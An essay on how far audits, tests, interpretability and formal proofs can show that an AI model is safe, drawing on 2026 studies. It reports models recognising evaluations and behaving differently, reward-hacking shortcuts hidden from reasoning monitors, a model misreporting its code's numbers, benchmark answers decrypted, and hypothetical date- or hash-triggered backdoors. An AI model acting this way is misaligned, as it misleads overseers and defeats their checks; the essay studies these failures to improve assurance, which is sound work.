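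The measurement is useful, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, readers cannot tell how much to discount the audit. Rates of misbehaviour in the other 57 per cent of transcripts, where the model showed no such awareness, would help, although those situations may also have been the least likely to prompt misbehaviour.

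An informal experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took 34 per cent of the time. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7 per cent. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covers a single environment, so the figures are tentative.

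The same researcher had at first been impressed by how rarely Fable 5.2 cheated on a wider benchmark, and assumed that the grader had flagged the few cases by mistake. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers its own code used. An auditor who expects to find no problem may explain away evidence of one.

### The 53-point gap

Even when researchers can read information from a model's internals, the model's behaviour may not reflect it. The best-known figure for this comes from medicine, and *The Open Box Fallacy* relies on it to argue that detection does not provide control. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small language models could identify patients who needed urgent attention. They used 400 written cases, including 144 that physicians had judged hazardous.

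One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1 per cent. The best probe trained on its activations to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones scored 98.2 per cent, which gives the 53-point gap.

Subtracting 45.1 per cent from 98.2 per cent does not give a share of anything, because the two numbers measure different things. The 45.1 per cent is sensitivity, the share of hazards that the model flagged. The 98.2 per cent is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe can rank cases almost perfectly and still miss many hazards if the threshold for raising an alarm is too high.

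Part of the gap also came from how the researchers read the model's answers. Their software looked for keywords and missed some urgent advice phrased in the third person, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's doctor. With better software, the model's measured sensitivity rose to 72.9 per cent, which would reduce the gap to about 25 points.

Some of the probe's success may reflect the style of the cases rather than the danger to the patient. A physician wrote half of the 400 cases, and 132 of those 200 were hazardous. The other half were real messages from patients, and only 12 of those were hazardous. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would score about 83 per cent on the same measure, though the researchers' probe did much better than that.

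#### Attempts to correct the errors

Basu and colleagues also tried to use the internal information to make the models flag the hazards they had missed, which is a stronger test of whether they had understood the mechanism. The results were poor:

- On the other model, whose design includes a layer of named medical concepts, changing the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers. Changing random concepts worked about as well.
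- A sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards in Qwen. Fixing the 20 strongest at the levels they had in correctly flagged cases changed no answers at all.
- Steering Qwen strongly along the direction that separated its correct answers from its misses corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of 65 correct answers.

The second result is the most useful for an auditor. Thousands of features correlated with the hazards, but the answers did not depend on the strongest of these features, at least at the layer the researchers changed. The autoencoder was weak, because it was trained on only these 400 cases, and it described each token with an average of 1,455 active features instead of a handful. A better autoencoder might have found features that affected the answers.

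The study covers small models and one task, so the exact size of the gap, 53 points, should not be assumed to hold for other models or tasks. Even so, a model may represent a hazard it does not mention, so the omission is poor evidence that the information is absent. Similarly, whether a feature for deception is active does not settle whether the model will deceive anyone, unless researchers have shown that the model's behaviour depends on that feature. The researchers suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person, which would not require the model to act on what the probe detects.

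### Written reasoning as an explanation

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than studying its activations, and a developer could look for a hidden aim this way if the chain of thought were a faithful and complete explanation. But a model can write one thing and do another even when it has no hidden aim. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, found that in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not reflect it. The scoring software checked only for a mention, so in some of these cases the model may have considered the correct step and rejected it.

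Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

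If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen open shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and might have concluded that the model was improving.

In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result agrees with the OpenAI experiment that Nanda cites, in which models trained to show no sign of cheating went on cheating.

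Avoiding the penalty preserves a useful source of evidence, but even at the start about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. Models also differ in how far they can control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, but nobody knew that when Google released it because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. A developer could have truthfully reported no known problem with the model's reasoning at that time.

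### What would justify a claim of absence

A claim that a danger is absent has to specify the danger and the conditions the claim covers. An auditor can examine the claim that a model does not release a payment over 10,000 euros, whoever the payee is, or that some behaviour occurs in fewer than one in a million ordinary conversations. The claim that a model has no hidden aims is too vague for any evidence to establish.

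If a developer claims that a danger is absent because an audit found nothing, the developer needs evidence of what the audit would have found. People other than the auditors should use many training methods to plant aims of many kinds in some models, then mix these with unaltered models so that the auditors do not know whether there is anything to find. This would measure false alarms as well as misses. Developers could also keep a public count of the faults discovered after each release and check which ones their earlier audits had missed. These faults would have arisen without being planted, so the count would help to show whether the miss rates measured with planted aims are realistic.

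Two independent audits can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a model, another finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The second team found half of the faults the first team found. If it also found half of all the faults in the model, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. The estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. A hidden aim is likely to be among the hardest to find, and if neither team's methods can detect it, it will not affect the estimate.

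A partial explanation can prove that a danger is absent if it includes a limit on what the unexplained part can do. The payment model holds a payment if A + B is at least 1. Suppose an auditor knows that A outputs 1 for every large payment, but knows only that B never outputs less than 0. The sum is then at least 1 for every large payment, so the model holds them all. If B could output −1, the sum for a large payment could be 0, and knowing what A does would not be enough to prove that the model holds it.

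This is a much more modest goal than full explanation, but verification software cannot yet establish such limits for a large language model, and a limit that covered every possible input might be too loose to be useful. Another option is to run only the part of the model that people understand and discard the rest, so that an exception in the discarded part could do no harm. The developer would lose any ability that depended on the discarded part. The developer would also have to be sure that the descriptions of the remaining part were accurate, since a feature labelled "large amount" might still respond differently to one account.

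## How much tests and proofs can establish without an explanation

People can test a model without understanding it, which is much of why tests appeal to philosophers such as London. Some proofs about a model don't require understanding it either, only knowing its parameters. But even a perfect test result supports only a limited conclusion, and we can calculate the limit with simple arithmetic.

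### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. After *n* clean cases, a tester can ask how high *p* would have to be for such a run to happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

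*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A tester who sees no failures in *n* cases can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would pass all *n* less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In the Utah acne pilot, physicians review every prescription for up to 500 patients. If none of those patients had a serious adverse event, the state could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. A system with a rate just under that limit would still harm nearly 600 of its next 100,000 patients. One serious event among the 500 would raise the limit to 0.95 per cent.

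### One in a billion

A tester needs three billion cases without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a billion. The target comes from aviation, where regulators require catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one during the service life of all the aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no higher than about one in a billion per hour. Even one billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

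In 1993, Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing to establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Models that extrapolate from how much the software improves as engineers fix faults do not avoid this problem.

Redundancy does not avoid the need for billions of hours of testing either. If three separately written programs each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three fail together in only one hour out of a billion. A few thousand hours of testing can confirm the individual rates. But to confirm by testing that the failures are independent, engineers would have to measure how often all three fail together, which takes billions of hours. The same applies to any set of AI safety checks that relies on independent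 errors to reach a very low failure rate.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a result that Bloomfield and Rushby repeat. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about 50 per cent. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the test. The chance of *m* more hours without failure is then *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n* and about 9 per cent when *m* is ten times *n*.

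Developers can run a language model many times in parallel, so three billion tests is less impractical for them than for an aircraft manufacturer. Judging the results is harder, because a person who read one transcript a minute without stopping would need about 5,700 years. If a second model read them instead and wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a million, people would still have about 3,000 false alarms to examine.

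### What prior evidence adds

Aircraft software does meet the target, because engineers also examine how it was designed and built. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this evidence reduces the testing required. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults. If it then runs for *n* hours without failing, they can expect it to run for another 10*n* hours without failing. They can also begin with a modest claim, since a new aircraft type may need to fly only 100,000 hours in its first year. Testing for 10,000 hours can support that claim, and each year without a failure provides evidence for the next.

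Most of this reassurance comes from the prior confidence. If engineers are 95 per cent confident before testing that a system has no faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing, the chance of a failure in the next 10*n* hours is under 4 per cent, however often a faulty version would fail. Before testing, that chance was already at most 5 per cent. If the engineers were only 50 per cent confident, the chance after the same test could be as high as about 40 per cent. With no prior confidence, it would be 91 per cent.

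Nobody can yet justify the 95 per cent for a learned model, because doing so would take the kind of understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present. A partial explanation might justify a lower figure, but more of the evidence would then have to come from tests.

### Counting the right cases

The rule of three depends on what counts as a case. If a model gives 3,000 correct answers in a row, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong. But if each job takes 50 answers, the test covered only 60 jobs, and the failure rate per job could be as high as 5 per cent.

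*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar difference on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, and scored 100 per cent when one success in four attempts was enough. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

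These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining errors involved interpreting pictures. The result still shows that a high score on single tries is weak evidence about a task where every answer matters.

The test cases must also resemble actual use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, testers have to draw them at random from an accurate description of that use, reproduce the real environment, judge every result correctly, and show that the future will be like the past. In the invented payment model, three million clean payments from ordinary traffic would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. If the thief then told 50 friends about the account, that figure would no longer describe the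 bank's risk.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, even if the test closely copies real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), the source of the Gemini 2.5 Pro score mentioned earlier. They showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The best score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

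*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 newer transcripts. All 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each closed developer's newest model scored highest among that developer's models. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because the transcripts and questions differ.

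The measurement is sensitive to which model wrote the transcript, a factor that accounted for 11 per cent of the variance in the judgments. Models from every developer tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues also measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer, and a model could hide the ability by deliberately answering wrongly.

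The rule of three can mislead even when a model recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it classifies a conversation as real use with high confidence, which happens in 30 per cent of real conversations but only 0.1 per cent of tests. In 3,000 tests, it would have about three opportunities to misbehave. If it behaved well in all three, the developer could rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent in such conversations, but applying the rule to all 3,000 tests would suggest a failure rate below one in 1,000.

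#### How recognition changes behaviour

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published in November 2026 by two OpenAI researchers, compares agents' behaviour in safety tests and in similar real situations. It covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

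When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents that they were being evaluated, performance did not change significantly. Telling them the test's correct objective shifted performance substantially, and telling them an incorrect one shifted it in the opposite direction. A test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

This appears to conflict with the informal experiment by peralice, in which one added line made Fable 5.2 take a shortcut far less often. But that line described what the benchmark measured, so it also hinted at the objective, and it had little effect on Fable 5.1. The experiment also included an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring and no deliberate bait, and Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. From this and other runs, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does, and had improved mainly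 on traps it could distinguish from ordinary work.

Tests of ability can also become unreliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure facts on the web, recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

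Developers could try to make tests impossible to recognise, but that gets harder as models improve. Alternatively, they could establish that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. The rule of three would then apply even to tests that the model recognised. To establish invariance, developers need observations of real use to compare with the tests, as Hsu and Arnesen had, but these are available only after the model is in use.

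### What tests do well

Tests are much better at showing that a model is unfit than at showing that it is safe. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases, 300 representative tests have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. One clear failure may be enough to stop a release, even if the tester doesn't know the cause.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that behavioural tests can detect some deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) gives deceptive behaviour as the reported reason. A model capable of some deception had therefore failed to deceive its testers, or had not tried. The case does not show how often a model that deceived people more selectively would pass.

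### Estimating events too rare to sample

Testers can estimate the rate of a rare failure through importance sampling, in which they deliberately choose cases where the failure is more likely and then correct for that choice. Suppose one large payment in a million goes to the thief's account. Ordinary sampling would probably find no such payment in 100,000 tests. A tester who suspects the account can make it 1,000 times as common, so that it appears in about 100 of those tests. If the system releases all 100 payments, each release counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, and the estimate is 0.1 failures in 100,000, or one in a million.

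Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes ARC experiments that compared such methods on language models with one to four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model choosing a particular word, such as "tree", as its most likely next word. The researchers picked words that the model chose between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They ran the model a billion times to find the true rates, but allowed each method only about as much computation as 100,000 runs.

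The best white-box method split the model's internal state just before the output into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part, so that 1,000 runs gave a million artificial cases. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than the importance-sampling methods, which used gradients to measure how much each input word affects the output and decide which words to make more common. Hilton classes the importance-sampling methods as black-box but admits that the boundary between black-box and white-box is a little arbitrary.

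Hilton doubts that black-box methods would work in the worst case. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles it reads, but an intelligent model might notice other inconsistencies. The trigger could also be defined by a cryptographic hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards, so no search would find the input that sets it off. Someone who examined the model's internals might still see that it contained a branch for such a trigger.

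#### Three conditions of one in a million

ARC uses a simple example to show how much knowledge of a model's structure could save. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring this by running the model would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples. ARC estimates that someone who knew the structure could measure the three conditions separately with about three million samples in total. This estimate is rough, because each condition would appear on average only once in a million samples, but even a hundred times as many samples would be far fewer than 10¹⁸.

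The calculation depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together because of a common cause, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too. Sampling cannot confirm independence at probabilities this low, so the evidence for it has to come from the structure of the model and its inputs.

ARC wants an algorithm to supply that evidence by deduction, which is a stricter standard than induction from samples. Suppose a network takes *n* yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tried so far. Sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. If ARC's algorithm had only a rough argument that the average should be 0, its estimate would be 100/2*ⁿ*, because nothing in that argument implies that the untried inputs resemble the others. ARC has not yet produced an estimate as good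 as sampling even for the 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo*.

### Proving a property of a network

Verification software can cover every input in a range without any sampling, by proving that no counterexample exists. A tiny network shows how it does this. Its input *x* is any number from 0 to 1, and it has two neurons:

*u* = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

*v* = max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

The output is *u* + *v*, and the user wants a proof that it never exceeds 0.6. Each neuron is either on, when it passes its total through unchanged, or off, when it outputs 0. Once the software fixes which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula. If only *u* is on, the output is *x* − 0.5, and if only *v* is on, it is 0.5 − *x*. Both are at most 0.5. If both neurons are off or exactly at their thresholds, the output is 0. These few checks prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

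The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰. Software can avoid checking most of them by working with ranges. Here, *u* and *v* each lie between 0 and 0.5, so their sum cannot exceed 1. That would immediately prove a limit of 1.2, but not one of 0.6, because this calculation leaves out that the two neurons cannot both be strongly active. To prove the lower limit, the software has to split the problem into cases again. Much of the progress in the field has come from calculating tighter ranges and splitting less often.

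#### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz, Barrett and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Reluplex* (2017). They studied 45 small networks developed for an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. Each network had 300 neurons, took in numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scored five possible instructions, such as "strong right" or "clear of conflict". The networks were meant to replace a table of instructions that took up more than two gigabytes.

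The team wrote down properties the networks should have, such as advising a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The software starts by ignoring the rule that connects each neuron's total to its output, looks for an unsafe solution, and repairs any neuron that breaks the rule. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when repairs keep failing. The software proved several properties for the input ranges the team had specified and found a counterexample to another, without anyone having to explain how the networks chose their advice.

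Verification has since reached much larger networks, though usually for narrower claims. By 2022 the field's annual competition included an image network with about 138 million parameters, but the property was local robustness, so each proof covered only small changes to one picture. In 2026 Hadad and colleagues used a leading verifier, α-β-CROWN, to obtain guarantees about circuits, but still only in the field's standard image networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques that developers use to divide large models among many chips. More chips help with larger networks, but they don't stop the number of cases from growing.

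### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Understanding a network can make a proof shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. With four numbers, each from a list of 64, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. A computer can try them all and find the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network. With 20 numbers, there are more than 10³⁵ inputs, which is too many to try.

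A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism, which is to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. The software can calculate how much attention a smaller number could take from a larger one in the worst case, then check that the copied answer still scores highest, without trying every sequence. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

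The main obstacle was the part of each network that had no visible pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they vary independently, they will mostly cancel, and their sum will usually be smaller than 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which every term is 0.01 and the sum is 1. As such errors accumulate through a network, the guaranteed accuracy can become too low to be useful even when the real accuracy is nearly perfect. ARC avoids this by presuming that terms are independent unless it finds a reason to think otherwise, but its estimates are therefore not proofs.

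These were very small models doing one task, so the result is mainly evidence about how proofs and explanations are related. Developers who hope to use proofs instead of explanations may find that, for a large model, any proof of manageable length requires an explanation.

### Why "safe" is hard to state

A solver needs an exact description of unsafe outputs. Engineers can write one for a collision-avoidance system, because its inputs are distances and angles and it can give only five instructions. But a language model outputs text, and whether a text is harmful may depend on who receives it and what they do next. For example, a reader can use a description of a software flaw to repair the flaw or to exploit it.

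Even local robustness, the standard property to verify for images, is hard to apply to language. Changing every pixel by a tiny amount leaves a picture of a bus looking like a bus, but adding the word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning. No simple measure of distance between texts separates changes that should affect the answer from those that should not.

A second model could classify the first model's outputs as safe or unsafe, as in ARC's example of a catastrophe detector. The user could then ask for a proof that the first model never produces an output that the detector flags. Even a perfect proof would not rule out catastrophic outputs that the detector misses, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

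This problem predates AI. In conventional engineering, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements and can in principle be perfectly accurate, from validation, which checks whether those requirements are right. They say that stating the assumptions about a system's environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the process. *The Open Box Fallacy* similarly argues that formal checks apply only within the formal system in which they are specified. The collision-avoidance proofs, for example, do not cover a faulty sensor that reports the wrong distance.

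### Checking the output instead

When people can state exactly what makes an answer correct, they can check each answer and may not need to prove anything about the model. Mathematics is the clearest example. A proof written for Lean, a programming language and proof checker, is a sequence of steps in a formal notation. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of how the author found the proof.

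This has allowed mathematicians to rely on results from models that nobody can explain, even though models of the same generation still make mistakes when counting coffee mugs. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came with a machine-checked proof. Kelly and colleagues also mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, both from 2026.

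A checker also makes the model's own reliability matter less. If a model finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of 100, the checker rejects the other 99, which wastes computation but does not let a false theorem through. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models always succeeded at least once in four attempts but were consistently right only about 86 per cent of the time. A perfect checker for those questions would bring the results close to 100 per cent.

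People still have to read the theorem, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Reading the theorem is usually far less work than reading the proof. People also have to trust the checker's kernel, a conventional program that engineers can study.

Few other tasks have a checker this good. Programmers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but they more often run tests. *The Open Box Fallacy* counts test suites as empirical evidence because they are incomplete, and Vaid's agents exploited this by writing code that satisfied a faulty test. An acne prescription has no formal definition of correctness, so a physician has to judge it. A checker also examines only what someone submits to it. While working on a proof, an agent could copy files that it had no permission to read, and a valid proof would still pass.

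### What each method would need to replace explanation

Testing could replace explanation if people can tolerate failures common enough to measure, draw test cases from real use, and recognise failures, and if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A system that chooses among a few skin creams comes close to meeting these conditions. If a failure must occur less than once in a billion cases, testers would need strong prior evidence about the system as well as test results. For a learned model, that evidence would probably have to include some explanation of its internals.

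Methods for estimating rare events could reduce the number of tests needed, but they would require either a sound reason to treat the causes of failure as independent or a way to find the inputs that make failure likely. ARC's algorithm would not require human understanding, but it would still derive such reasons from an explanation, one that no person could read.

A proof would need both an exact definition of the danger and software that could handle a model with many billions of parameters. If better explanations remain the main way to shorten proofs, progress on proofs will depend partly on progress in interpretability. Checking a model's outputs requires neither an explanation of the model nor a proof about it, but every action that could do serious harm would have to pass through the checker.
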